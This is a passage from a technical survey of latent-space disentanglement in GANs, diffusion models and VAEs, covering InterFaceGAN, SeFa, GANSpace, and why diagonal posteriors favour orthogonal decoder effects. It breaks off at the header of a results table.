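On the extreme portraits held back from training, the boundaries classified 95.6% to 100% of the codes correctly. On the other 480,000 portraits, which include all the ambiguous ones, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. PGGAN had learned to separate these attributes without attribute labels. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 defective portraits by hand and found a boundary for picture quality. Moving codes across it repaired some of the faces.

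These accuracies show that a code contains the attributes in a roughly linear form, but not that moving along a normal changes only one attribute. The edits also work only over a limited range. Almost every random code lies within five units of a given boundary, and a code moved much further away no longer produces the same person.

### What the cosines measure

To study how attributes mix, Shen and colleagues assume that each attribute's score is proportional to the code's signed distance from the boundary:

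sᵢ = λᵢ (nᵢ·z)

where λᵢ is the sensitivity of the score. If z is standard normal, the correlation between two scores is exactly nᵢ·nⱼ, the cosine of the angle between the two normals. Two attributes are then independent when their normals are orthogonal. Latent orthogonality and statistical independence, which are different properties in general, coincide here because the score is linear and the distribution of codes is round.

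The assumption holds well for PGGAN. The normals for pose and smile have absolute cosines of at most 0.10 with all the others, and the corresponding correlations are close to zero. The cosines and correlations among age, gender and eyeglasses are larger.

| Attributes | Cosine between normals | Correlation of scores | Relative effect of first on second | Relative effect of second on first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
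| Age, gender | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Age, eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Gender, eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The last two columns come from re-scoring, a test in the journal version of the work, *InterFaceGAN* (2020). The test moves 2,000 codes along one attribute's normal and uses the classifier to measure how all five scores change. For example, editing age raises the gender score by 0.35 on average (towards male), while editing gender raises it by 0.59, so the relative effect is 0.35/0.59 ≈ 0.59. Both relative effects scatter around the cosine, which they would equal if the linear model were exact and every edit used the same step size.

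*InterFaceGAN* notes that re-scoring, unlike a cosine, is asymmetric. Editing eyeglasses raises the age score by 0.19, but editing age raises the eyeglasses score by only 0.08. Most of this difference arises because the eyeglasses score is hard to move. In the table, even the eyeglasses direction raises it by only 0.24. However, a real asymmetry remains between gender and eyeglasses.

In PGGAN, the cosines mainly reflect which attributes occur together in the generated portraits. These correlations resemble those in the training photographs, where older men are more likely to wear glasses. The generator may therefore be able to age a face without making it look more male, even if the cosine between the age and gender directions is 0.5.

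### Subtracting one attribute from another

To separate two attributes, Shen and colleagues remove from one normal its component along the other:

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

The new direction is orthogonal to n₂, so moving along it leaves n₂·z unchanged. The cosine between the age direction (n₁) and the gender direction (n₂) is 0.49, so removing the gender component turns the age direction by 29 degrees. A step of the same length then changes age 0.87 times as much as before, which is a small loss. In Shen and colleagues' examples, ageing a woman's face along the original normal makes it look male, while the new direction largely avoids this. Subtracting two components at once let them add eyeglasses without changing age or gender.

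Two editing directions can separate two attributes without being orthogonal to each other. The direction for age alone is orthogonal to the normal for gender, and the direction for gender alone is orthogonal to the normal for age, but the two directions are 119 degrees apart (a cosine of −0.49). If each attribute's score follows the linear model, making these directions orthogonal to each other would bring back side effects for at least one of them.

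The subtraction also has a blind spot. In StyleGAN's space W, almost all the normals are already orthogonal, so there is next to nothing to subtract. Yet when Shen and colleagues moved a code along the age normal, the face grew older and acquired glasses. They conclude that StyleGAN had learned "an eyeglasses-included age direction" that happens to be orthogonal to the direction for eyeglasses. *InterFaceGAN* suggests that the linear boundaries in W may also be inaccurate. The formula that links cosines to correlations doesn't apply there in any case, since the codes w do not have a round normal distribution. (Random directions in a space of 512 dimensions are nearly orthogonal too, so small cosines are not surprising.)

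### SeFa: the directions a layer stretches most

A search that uses labels can find only attributes that somebody thought of and trained a classifier to recognise. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) presents SeFa ("semantic factorization"), a method that needs no labels or images and computes the directions from the generator's weights in less than a second.

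The first step of most GAN generators is an affine map, y = Az + b, where A is a matrix of learned weights and b a fixed vector. Moving the code by α along a unit vector n gives

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The added term αAn is the same for every code z. This is a reason to expect directions that work consistently from one picture to the next, at least as far as the first layer. If An is zero, the picture does not change at all, so Shen and Zhou look for the directions that make An as long as possible:

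maximise |An|² = nᵀAᵀAn, subject to nᵀn = 1

A Lagrange multiplier λ accounts for the constraint. Setting the derivative of nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1) to zero gives

AᵀAn = λn

so n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ shows that |An|² = λ, which means that the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

For k directions, Shen and Zhou maximise the sum of the squared lengths |Anᵢ|², requiring only that each nᵢ have length one. Taken literally, the best solution would be k copies of the same eigenvector. They avoid this by choosing the eigenvectors that belong to the k largest eigenvalues, so that the directions differ. This choice is what makes the directions orthogonal. For two eigenvectors with different eigenvalues,

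λᵢ(nᵢ·nⱼ) = (AᵀAnᵢ)·nⱼ = nᵢ·(AᵀAnⱼ) = λⱼ(nᵢ·nⱼ)

which is possible only if nᵢ·nⱼ = 0. Their effects on the first layer are orthogonal as well, because

(Anᵢ)·(Anⱼ) = nᵢᵀAᵀAnⱼ = λⱼ(nᵢ·nⱼ) = 0

In the earlier decoder with two latent variables and three pixels, SeFa would return the axes turned by 4.8 degrees, the only pair orthogonal in both ways. It would find such a pair for any matrix, including one filled with random numbers. Because the method imposes both kinds of orthogonality, neither is evidence about what the GAN learned.

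The two directions have orthogonal effects on the first layer's output, but later layers may not keep those effects orthogonal. Let K be the Jacobian of everything after the first layer. The directions change the picture by KAnᵢ and KAnⱼ, whose inner product, (Anᵢ)ᵀKᵀK(Anⱼ), is generally not zero. For example, if the effects on the first layer's output (y₁, y₂) are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the next layer outputs y₁ + y₂ and y₂, the effects become (2, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. In a real generator, K also varies with the latent code, so the angle between the two effects can differ from one picture to another.

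For StyleGAN, which feeds w to every layer, Shen and Zhou stack the weight matrices of the chosen layers into one tall matrix A. The effects of two directions are then orthogonal only over the whole stack. They can overlap in one layer as long as the overlaps cancel when summed over all the chosen layers.

SeFa has another weakness when two factors are equally strong. Suppose two orthogonal latent directions carry one factor each, and their effects on the first layer have length one and inner product c. In these coordinates, AᵀA has ones on its diagonal and c elsewhere, so its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 for every nonzero c. Even if c is only 0.01, SeFa returns the sum and difference of the two factors rather than either factor alone. The two lamps, whose effects had a cosine of 0.71, are an example.

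### GANSpace: principal components of sampled codes

GANSpace, the method of Härkönen and colleagues, uses the distribution of StyleGAN's codes instead of the weights that act on them. It draws a million random codes z, computes w for each, and applies PCA to the results. The principal components form the columns of a matrix V, and the user edits a picture by changing the coordinates x in

w′ = w + Vx

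PCA always gives orthogonal components, so this method also imposes orthogonality in the latent space. The order of the components is the useful part, because in StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, large changes of viewpoint and layout occur only in about the first 20 of the 512 components. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight coordinates of a cat picture and randomised the other 504, the pose stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance and the background changed. As a control, which many demonstrations of this kind lack, they fixed eight random directions instead, and almost everything changed.

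They also found that the principal coordinates in StyleGAN2 are nearly independent, whereas PCA guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. For the face model, each coordinate had an entropy between 6.9 and 8.7 bits when its values were sorted into 1,000 bins, and any two coordinates shared at most 0.3 bits of information.

Some of these coordinates are entangled, even though they should be well disentangled by the standards of the statistical view. The first component controls gender fairly cleanly, but the second changes both head rotation and gender. Restricting the second component to the first three layers gives a purer rotation. Other combinations of a component and a range of layers control hair colour or lighting. PCA uses no labels, but a person has to find these ranges by trial and error, so the final controls depend partly on human judgement.

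Even with this treatment, some attributes still change together. Making a car look sportier puts it on an open road, and making it look more like a family car moves it to woods or city streets. Turning a dog's head often opens its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues attribute such effects to the training photographs. Some edits also depend on the starting picture. For example, the direction that adds wrinkles to adult faces does almost nothing to a child's. We can't say that a fixed direction represents a factor if its effect disappears in part of the latent space.

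BigGAN has no space like W, so GANSpace applies PCA to the activations of the generator's first linear layer. For each component, it then uses regression to find the latent direction uₖ that best predicts the codes z from the component's coordinate xₖ. The regression has no orthogonality constraint, but the directions are still orthogonal, up to sampling error, because the codes have equal variance in every direction and the layer is affine. With unlimited samples, uₖ is an eigenvector of AᵀA divided by the square root of its eigenvalue. GANSpace would thus find the same directions as SeFa applied to that layer, but more slowly.

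For StyleGAN, the two methods differ. GANSpace does not account for how strongly the layers respond to w, while SeFa does not account for how much w varies along each direction. Shen and Zhou, who invented SeFa, compared the two on a StyleGAN trained on faces and found a modest lead for SeFa. Its average re-scoring result was 0.38, against 0.33 for GANSpace, and users preferred its edits in 59% of 2,000 comparisons.

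Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs*, object to a different step, in which PCA flattens each activation from a three-dimensional block of numbers (channels, height and width) into one long list. They keep the block intact and compute a separate orthonormal basis for each dimension. A regression then maps the edits back to the latent space, where the resulting directions need not be orthogonal. Changes along the channels mostly affect style, such as hair colour, while changes along height and width can turn or tilt the head.

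To test this, Oldfield and colleagues edited hair colour, left–right head rotation and up–down head tilt in 100 PGGAN portraits, and measured the results with a commercial face-analysis service. Their edits had smaller side effects than those made with GANSpace, SeFa or Voynov and Babenko's method. For example, GANSpace's direction for tilting the head also changed the hair colour. However, the researchers picked the directions by hand for every method, and the test covered only three attributes in one generator.

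### Directions that a classifier can tell apart

SeFa never looks at a picture, and GANSpace does so only when a person inspects the results. Voynov and Babenko use the pictures themselves. They begin with a matrix D whose K columns are candidate directions, and train it together with a second network R, the reconstructor. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random code z, a column number k and a shift ε between −6 and 6.
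2. Generate two pictures, one from z and one from z + εdₖ, where dₖ is column k of D.
3. Have R look at both pictures and guess k and ε.
4. Adjust D and R to reduce the classification error for k plus 0.25 times the absolute error in ε.

The generator stays fixed. R can identify the direction reliably only if the K directions change the picture in recognisably different ways, so training pushes the columns of D apart. Voynov and Babenko put "orthogonal" in quotation marks when they describe the goal as orthogonal image transformations. They mean that the changes are easy to tell apart, not that the pixel changes have a zero inner product.

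This method doesn't require latent directions to be orthogonal, though orthogonality can help keep them from duplicating each other. When Voynov and Babenko left D unconstrained, its columns often grew very long, because an enormous shift turns every picture into nearly the same one and makes the direction easy to guess. They therefore tried two versions, one with columns of length one and another whose columns are also mutually orthogonal. Both found similar sets of directions. They used the orthogonal version for anime faces and BigGAN, where it gave more varied or interesting results, and the version that only fixes length for handwritten digits and PGGAN.

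Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision then judged the directions. A direction counted as interpretable if it worked consistently across ten pictures and affected a single, easily named factor. The next table gives the share of directions that passed, along with the reconstructor's accuracy. The comparison sets are the coordinate axes and a set of random orthogonal directions.

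| Generator | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: axes | Accuracy: learned | Interpretable: random | Interpretable: axes | Interpretable: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| PGGAN portraits | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| BigGAN | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

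The learned directions were much better than the others for digits and anime faces. For PGGAN they barely beat random directions, and for BigGAN they barely beat the axes. (BigGAN's axes are probably special because the model sends different parts of its code to different layers.)

The row for anime faces shows that the training goal has little to do with interpretability. A classifier could identify random directions 85% of the time, but the judges found none of them interpretable. It identified the learned directions 99% of the time, and the judges found only about a quarter of those interpretable. In every row, the random directions were exactly orthogonal, but the judges found at most 29% of them interpretable.

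One of the directions learned from BigGAN turns the background white and leaves the object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to outline objects automatically, then trained a segmentation network on the outlines. On real photographs, the network was competitive with other methods that use only category labels. Nobody had planned for this direction, and a search based on attribute labels would have missed it.

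### How SeFa's directions score

Shen and Zhou also tested SeFa with ten human annotators. They took the top 50 eigenvectors from the bottom, middle and top layers of generators trained on five kinds of images (anime faces, cats, cars, churches and street scenes), and asked the annotators how many directions caused an obvious change and how many were meaningful. The counts below are totals across the five generators.

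| Layers | Directions | Larger count | Smaller count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 250 | 61 | 60 |
| Middle | 250 | 120 | 93 |
| Top | 250 | 220 | 170 |

The paper's caption labels the larger count as meaningful directions and the smaller as directions that cause an obvious change. The labels are probably swapped, since a direction can hardly be meaningful if it changes nothing obvious. If so, about 80% of the directions with a visible effect were meaningful, and most eigenvectors from the bottom layers had no visible effect. The study had no random directions for comparison. Its test was also weaker than Voynov and Babenko's, because a change from a young woman to an old man is meaningful but involves two factors.

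The conference version of the paper, *Closed Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2021), tests this directly by re-scoring 2,000 PGGAN portraits after moving them along the SeFa direction chosen for each attribute. It reports the average change in all five scores.

| Change in score | Pose direction | Gender direction | Age direction | Glasses direction | Smile direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
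| Pose | 0.51 | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Gender | −0.11 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Age | −0.07 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Glasses | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| Smile | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.42 |

The columns for the gender and glasses directions are identical, so a single direction evidently represents both attributes. It raises the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by only 0.09. The eyeglasses label fits it poorly, since the age direction changes the glasses score slightly more and the smile direction lowers it by almost twice as much.

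Shen and Zhou write that age and eyeglasses share a direction because the training data is biased, since older people are more likely to wear glasses. In the table, however, gender and glasses share a direction, although it also changes age a great deal. They also say that SeFa fails to find a direction for eyeglasses because it looks only for large variations, and glasses are not one. This second explanation fits the numbers better, because a direction that had merged glasses with age and gender due to their occurring together would probably add glasses more often than this one does.

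Labels help only partly. InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction in the same generator raises the glasses score by 0.24, well above 0.09, but raises the gender score even more, by 0.37.

The most telling comparison is between SeFa's directions for gender and age. They are different eigenvectors of the same matrix, so they are exactly orthogonal both in latent space and in their effects on the first layer. Yet the gender direction changes age by 0.46, more than the age direction does, and the age direction changes gender by −0.25. So neither kind of orthogonality separates the attributes here. This table is not evidence against a different approach, which adds a penalty during training to make the effects orthogonal in the image itself.

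### Diffusion models

Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2021, when GANs were the leading image generators. Diffusion models are harder to search for such directions because they have no single compact code. They start from noise with as many entries as the image they generate, which is often a compressed version of the final image.

In 2022 Kwon and colleagues found a substitute in h-space, the activations in the middle layer of the U-Net, the network that removes noise in many diffusion models. The GAN methods carried over to it quite directly. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) applied PCA there, as in GANSpace, and found directions for pose, smile, gender and age. Moving further along a random direction hardly changed the picture at first, then ruined it. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained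 Diffusion Models* (2023) trained a reconstructor, as Voynov and Babenko had done. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) decomposed the Jacobian of the U-Net's first half, in the spirit of SeFa. It describes the attributes its directions control as "mostly disentangled" and notes that the noisy images lie on a curved surface, which limits how far one can move in a straight line.

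More recent papers disagree on how much an ordinary diffusion model provides without further training. *SCALEX* (2025) still searches h-space. It obtains directions from text prompts without training and reports that they can be reused across random starts and denoising steps. In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that diffusion models lack the disentanglement that emerged by itself in GANs, so their method adds small trained components.

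SliderSpace generates about 5,000 images from one prompt and converts each to an embedding with CLIP, a network that represents the content of images and text as vectors. PCA on these embeddings gives orthogonal target directions. For each target, Gandikota and colleagues train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to change images so that their embeddings move in that direction. This imposes a form of effect orthogonality, measured in embeddings rather than pixels, to the extent that the training succeeds. Finding 64 directions takes less than two hours on one graphics processor. The method also works on newer models built without a U-Net.

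Users compared images made with random combinations of these sliders with images from the unmodified model. They judged the slider images more diverse in 72.4% of cases and more useful in 66.0%. This is good evidence that the sliders expose variety, but it doesn't show that each slider changes only one thing. Showing that would require something like re-scoring.

Other papers search for directions in different spaces. *DiffEx* (2025) looks in the code of an encoder trained alongside a diffusion model, to explain what a classifier of microscope images responds to. *ELROND* (2026) generates several images from one prompt and traces the differences between them back to a word in the prompt. It then separates the resulting gradients into directions, either with PCA or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few features out of a large learned set. PCA makes the directions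 orthogonal by construction, but a sparse autoencoder does not guarantee this, and its directions cannot all be orthogonal if it has more features than the space has dimensions.

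## Why VAE axes line up with factors: independence or orthogonality

SeFa and GANSpace have to search for useful directions because a GAN's axes are usually no more useful than random directions. A trained VAE often needs no search, since some of its latent variables already control one recognisable factor each. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) described it as an open question why the codes of a β-VAE line up with factors that people find natural.

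The VAE's lower bound doesn't favour any particular axes if the encoder's Gaussians can have correlated variables, so something in how people train VAEs must make the axes line up with factors. The two main candidates are the pressure towards independent latent variables and the encoder's diagonal covariance matrix, which favours latent variables with orthogonal effects on the decoder's output.

### Independence leaves the tie unbroken

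The statistical view attributes this alignment to total correlation, one of the three parts of the average KL term. In an ordinary VAE, however, total correlation can't determine the rotation. Total correlation and the per-variable KL sum to KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), the divergence of the distribution of all codes from the prior. The prior is the same in every direction, so rotating the codes leaves this sum unchanged, and any drop in total correlation is offset by an equal rise in the per-variable KL.

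Suppose two independent factors are uniform with variance 1, so the codes fill a square. The two parts, in natural-log units, are as follows.

| Axes | Total correlation | Per-variable KL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the sides of the square | 0 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| Turned by 45° | 0.307 | 0.046 | 0.353 |

Rotating the axes makes the latent variables dependent, which increases one part of the KL penalty. It also brings each variable's distribution closer to normal, because a sum of independent variables is closer to normal than its parts, and this reduces a second part by exactly the same amount. The third part, the mutual information between code and image, doesn't change under rotation. A β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β, so rotation doesn't change its total penalty either.

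The two sums differ for the β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, because these models put extra weight on total correlation alone. With β = 4, the sums for a β-TCVAE would be 0.353 and 1.27. Independence can therefore help align the axes in these models, but it doesn't explain why a plain VAE or β-VAE aligns them.

Simon and colleagues make a related argument from normalising flows. Training a flow with a standard normal prior also penalises total correlation and per-variable KL, yet ordinary flows don't produce disentangled codes.

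### Noise costs least when effects are orthogonal

Rolínek and colleagues trace the alignment to the diagonal covariance matrix. Their argument concerns the noise that the encoder adds to each code during training:

1. **Separate the active variables from the passive ones.** A trained VAE usually ignores some of its latent variables. For these passive variables, the encoder outputs a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 whatever the image, and the decoder disregards them. The active variables carry information, and their noise variance σⱼ² is far below 1.
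2. **Simplify the KL term.** For an active variable, σⱼ² is negligible beside −log σⱼ², so the KL term is close to ½(μⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1). It acts as a charge for precision: the smaller the noise, the higher the charge.
3. **Work out the damage to the image.** The noise ε moves the decoded image by about Jε. Because the covariance is diagonal, the noise in one variable is uncorrelated with the noise in any other, and the expected squared change is Σⱼ σⱼ²|Jⱼ|², where Jⱼ is column j of the Jacobian.
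4. **Spend a fixed precision budget.** Fixing the total charge for precision fixes the product of the σⱼ². The damage is then smallest when every variable contributes equally, so variables with strong effects get little noise. For d active variables, the minimum is d times the d-th root of ∏ⱼ σⱼ²|Jⱼ|².
5. **Rotate the axes.** With the σⱼ² product fixed, only the product of the column lengths can still change. Rotation preserves the volume that the columns span, and by Hadamard's inequality the product of their lengths is smallest when the columns are orthogonal.

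Rolínek and colleagues prove that every local minimum of this problem is global and that the Jacobian columns are orthogonal at each one. In their experiments, the simplified KL term stayed within 3% of the exact one for at least the last 90% of training.

The theorem concerns a simplified problem, though, in which the reconstruction from the mean code is fixed, the decoder is linear around each image, and each image can have its own rotation. A real decoder is one network, so the rotations for similar images must be compatible. The theorem doesn't guarantee that compatible rotations exist or that training will find them.

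### Three rotations of the same decoder

The earlier decoder with two latent variables and three pixels shows how large the effect can be. Its columns have squared lengths 50 and 3, so the expected damage is 50σ₁² + 3σ₂². If the product of the two noise variances is 1, the best choice is σ₁² = 0.245 and σ₂² = 4.08. Each variable then contributes 12.25, for a total of 24.5. (A different precision budget would multiply all the costs by the same factor.)

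| Axes | Squared column lengths | Lowest cost, diagonal covariance | Lowest cost, full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50, 3 | 24.5 | 23.2 |
| Turned by 45° | 30.5, 22.5 | 52.4 | 23.2 |
| Turned by about 4.8°, so the columns are orthogonal | 50.3, 2.7 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

Rolínek and colleagues compare the first two rows to show why rotation matters. On the original axes, one variable has a strong effect and the other a weak one, so the encoder can represent the weak variable less precisely. After a 45-degree rotation, both variables have strong effects and need precision, which more than doubles the penalty for precision.

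The last column shows what the diagonal covariance contributes. With a full covariance matrix, the noise can be small along directions that change the image strongly and larger along the others, even when those directions don't match the latent axes. It can therefore reach the minimum of 23.2 with any axes, so no rotation is better than another.

This cost is closely related to the Hadamard gap. With two latent variables, the gap equals the log of the ratio of the diagonal cost to the minimum.

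### Distance to orthogonality

To test the argument on trained models, Rolínek and colleagues introduced a measure called distance to orthogonality. It uses the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian,

J = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are orthogonal latent directions whose effects on the image are also orthogonal, and the diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, are the strengths of those effects. If each column of V lies along a coordinate axis, V is a signed permutation matrix: each row and each column has a single nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1. The distance to orthogonality is the size of the difference between V and the nearest such matrix P(V), averaged over images:

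DtO = average of ‖V − P(V)‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For the small decoder, DtO is 0.12 with the original axes, 0.97 after the 45-degree turn and 0 when the columns are orthogonal.

Despite its name, DtO can be large when the Jacobian columns are orthogonal or nearly so. Suppose two orthogonal directions have effects of strength 1 and 1.01, and the axes lie at 45 degrees to them. The columns are then 89.4 degrees apart, but DtO is 1.08, its maximum for two variables. If the strengths are exactly equal, every rotation gives orthogonal columns and V is arbitrary. DtO measures whether the axes align with the singular directions, which is equivalent to the columns being orthogonal only when the strengths differ.

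In their main test, Rolínek and colleagues compared an ordinary β-VAE with a version whose encoder could output a full covariance matrix. They used dSprites, the dataset of simple flat shapes, and gave each model five latent variables. Their disentanglement score resembles MIG but replaces mutual information with a measure of how well each latent variable predicts a factor.

| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance to orthogonality |
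|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| β-VAE with full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

The full covariance removed most of the alignment and brought the β-VAE close to a random decoder. Runs of the ordinary β-VAE with a lower DtO also tended to have higher disentanglement scores. These results are good evidence that the diagonal covariance matters, but a DtO of 0.76 is still far from zero, and a disentanglement score of 0.33 is modest.

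Another of their experiments separates independence from orthogonality more clearly. They drew two independent factors uniformly from a square, embedded the square in three dimensions and trained a linear β-VAE on the resulting data. ICA could recover these factors, since they are independent and not normally distributed. But when both factors had the same scale, the β-VAE's axes pointed in a different direction on each run, and the average disentanglement score was 0.51. Making one factor 1.2 times as strong as the other raised the score to 0.76, and a ratio of 1.5 raised it to 0.98. The factors were independent in every case. Only their relative strength changed, which matters for PCA and the noise argument but not for independence.

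### The lower bound contains the Hadamard gap

Kumar and Poole extended this explanation in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020). According to *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024), they derived a more general approximate relationship between the encoder's covariance and the decoder's derivatives. They also showed that penalising non-orthogonal Jacobian columns directly improves disentanglement, which supports a causal role for orthogonality.

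Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, found an exact form of the relationship in the limit where the decoder adds almost no noise to the image. Let v be the noise variance that the decoder assumes for each pixel. As v approaches zero, the best encoder inverts the decoder, and the lower bound becomes

lower bound ≈ log p(x) − Hadamard gap

The lower bound falls short of log p(x) by the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution q(z|x) to the true posterior p(z|x). When v is small, the true posterior is close to a Gaussian with inverse covariance JᵀJ/v. The best diagonal Gaussian has variances v/|Jⱼ|². Substituting both into the formula for the KL divergence between Gaussians cancels v and leaves the Hadamard gap. A diagonal posterior fits the true one exactly only if the effects are orthogonal, and any mismatch lowers the training objective.

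So in this limit, a VAE maximises the same objective as a flow that uses the Hadamard gap as a penalty with weight 1. In Reizinger and colleagues' experiments on artificial data and images, VAEs also recovered the true factors when the factors' effects were orthogonal. But the proof assumes an encoder of unlimited flexibility and as many latent variables as pixel values, whereas a typical image VAE has far fewer latent variables.

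Allen drops the small-noise assumption. For the best Gaussian posterior, with covariance matrix C,

C⁻¹ = I + (1/βv) E[JᵀJ − Σₚ rₚHₚ]

Here rₚ is the reconstruction error in pixel p, Hₚ is the matrix of that pixel's second derivatives with respect to the code, and the average is over codes drawn from the posterior. A linear decoder has no second derivatives, so C can be diagonal only if JᵀJ is diagonal, meaning the effects are orthogonal. For a nonlinear decoder, only the average of the whole bracket has to be diagonal. The second-derivative term, or entries of opposite sign at other codes, can cancel off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ. This may be one reason VAEs disentangle unreliably.

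The identity also suggests that raising β has the same effect as assuming noisier images, which widens the posteriors. The condition then applies over a larger region of the latent space for each image, and the regions of neighbouring images overlap more. This would explain why a higher β gives blurrier pictures and better-aligned axes, although raising β also moves the model away from the low-noise limit that Reizinger and colleagues studied.

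Allen trained VAEs with ten latent variables on the flat shapes, using several values of β. MIG and the diagonality of the decoder's derivatives both broadly increased with β when the covariance was diagonal, but neither showed a clear trend when it was full.

His definition of disentanglement requires the distribution of images to split into independent one-dimensional parts, one for each latent axis. He proves that, with an independent prior, this happens exactly when the latent variables have orthogonal effects on the image and the strength of each effect depends only on its own variable. The polar code for a ball's position fails the second condition because turning through a given angle moves the ball further when it is far from the centre.

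The condition on strengths is restrictive. When it holds, stretching each latent variable separately can give every effect length one at every code. This makes the generator a local isometry, the strict condition that Horan and colleagues used. Even simple pictures can violate the condition on strengths. If an object varies in size and colour, a change of colour affects more pixels when the object is large, so the strength of the colour effect depends on size. By Allen's definition, no code with one variable for size and one for colour would then be disentangled.

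Allen also proves that a VAE identifies the true factors if the data and the learned decoder both meet his conditions and certain eigenvalues are distinct. But when a linear generator has normally distributed sources with overlapping effects, he defines the true factors as the principal components, because the original sources can't be recovered from the images. If the two lamps had normally distributed dimmer settings, the true factors by this definition would be the sum and difference of the settings rather than the individual settings.

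### Replacing the diagonal posterior with a flow

Simon and colleagues tested the role of the posterior again in 2026. They replaced the diagonal Gaussian posterior of a β-VAE with a normalising flow, which can represent tilted and curved distributions, and kept the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same. They trained ten models of each kind on the flat shapes and on 3DShapes, the room pictures from earlier sections.

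| Dataset and score | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | β-VAE with flow posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, MIG | 0.107 | 0.164 | 0.178 | 0.044 |
| dSprites, DCI disentanglement | 0.188 | 0.253 | 0.296 | 0.098 |
| 3DShapes, MIG | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.290 | 0.062 |
| 3DShapes, DCI disentanglement | 0.535 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.184 |

The flow posterior lowered every score by about half or more. If matching the independent prior more closely disentangled a code, a more flexible posterior should have raised the scores. The formula for the objective, including its pressure towards independence, had not changed, so Simon and colleagues conclude that removing the bias towards orthogonal effects lowered the scores.

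The conclusion is plausible, but the flow changes more than the angles between effects. A flexible posterior can follow the true one more closely, which may change how much information the code holds and how many latent variables the model uses. It also adds parameters, and its KL term generally has no closed form, so training has to estimate it from samples. Disentanglement scores may also be computed differently, because they usually take the posterior mean as the code, and a flow posterior has no simple formula for its mean. Simon and colleagues report no reconstruction errors, KL values or Jacobian angles for these models, so it isn't clear how much each change matters.

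The full-covariance experiment from 2019 is a cleaner test than the flow experiment because its posterior is still Gaussian and differs only in allowing correlations between latent dimensions. The disentanglement score dropped similarly, from 0.33 to 0.12, and DtO rose as expected. A useful further test would be to add a penalty on the Hadamard gap to the flow-posterior model. If the loss of orthogonality caused the drop, the scores should recover.

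The same table gives some support to independence. FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE, which put extra weight on penalizing total correlation, have higher averages than the β-VAE in every row. But both keep the diagonal posterior, so we can't tell from these results whether penalizing total correlation would align the axes without a diagonal posterior.

### Small changes to the pictures

Orthogonality may explain why a VAE learns particular axes, but those axes need not match the labelled factors. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) argue in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that VAEs succeed on the standard datasets because the labelled factors happen to lie along local principal components.

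Orthogonality alone doesn't single out one code, which leaves a gap in the 2019 argument. They first close this gap by proving that, for a linear VAE, the code with the lowest loss is the one that PCA finds. In the two-lamp example, if every latent variable has variance 1 and the product of the noise variances is also 1, the losses are as follows.

| Code | Squared column lengths | Orthogonal effects | Lowest cost |
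|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp, ceiling light | 1, 1 | No | 2.00 |
| Left brightness, right brightness | 1.5, 0.5 | Yes | 1.73 |
| Sum, difference (PCA) | 1.71, 0.29 | Yes | 1.41 |

A linear VAE would choose the sum and difference, which match neither the lamps nor the two halves of the picture.

For a nonlinear VAE, the noise reaches only a small region around each code, so the local pattern of variation determines the axes. Zietlow and colleagues therefore tried to change the local pattern while leaving the factors alone:

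1. Train a β-VAE several times and keep the most disentangled and the most entangled model, as judged by MIG.
2. Train another network to add a faint pattern to each picture, chosen so that the entangled code becomes better for reconstruction and the disentangled code worse.
3. Apply the patterns to the whole dataset and train new models on it.

The patterns changed each pixel by at most 0.1 on the flat shapes and 0.175 on the room pictures. As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same size. They also tested SlowVAE and permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which both learn from sequences of pictures. PCL is a form of nonlinear ICA, not a VAE. The table gives average MIG over ten seeds.

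| Method | Shapes: original | Shapes: pattern | Shapes: noise | Rooms: original | Rooms: pattern | Rooms: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
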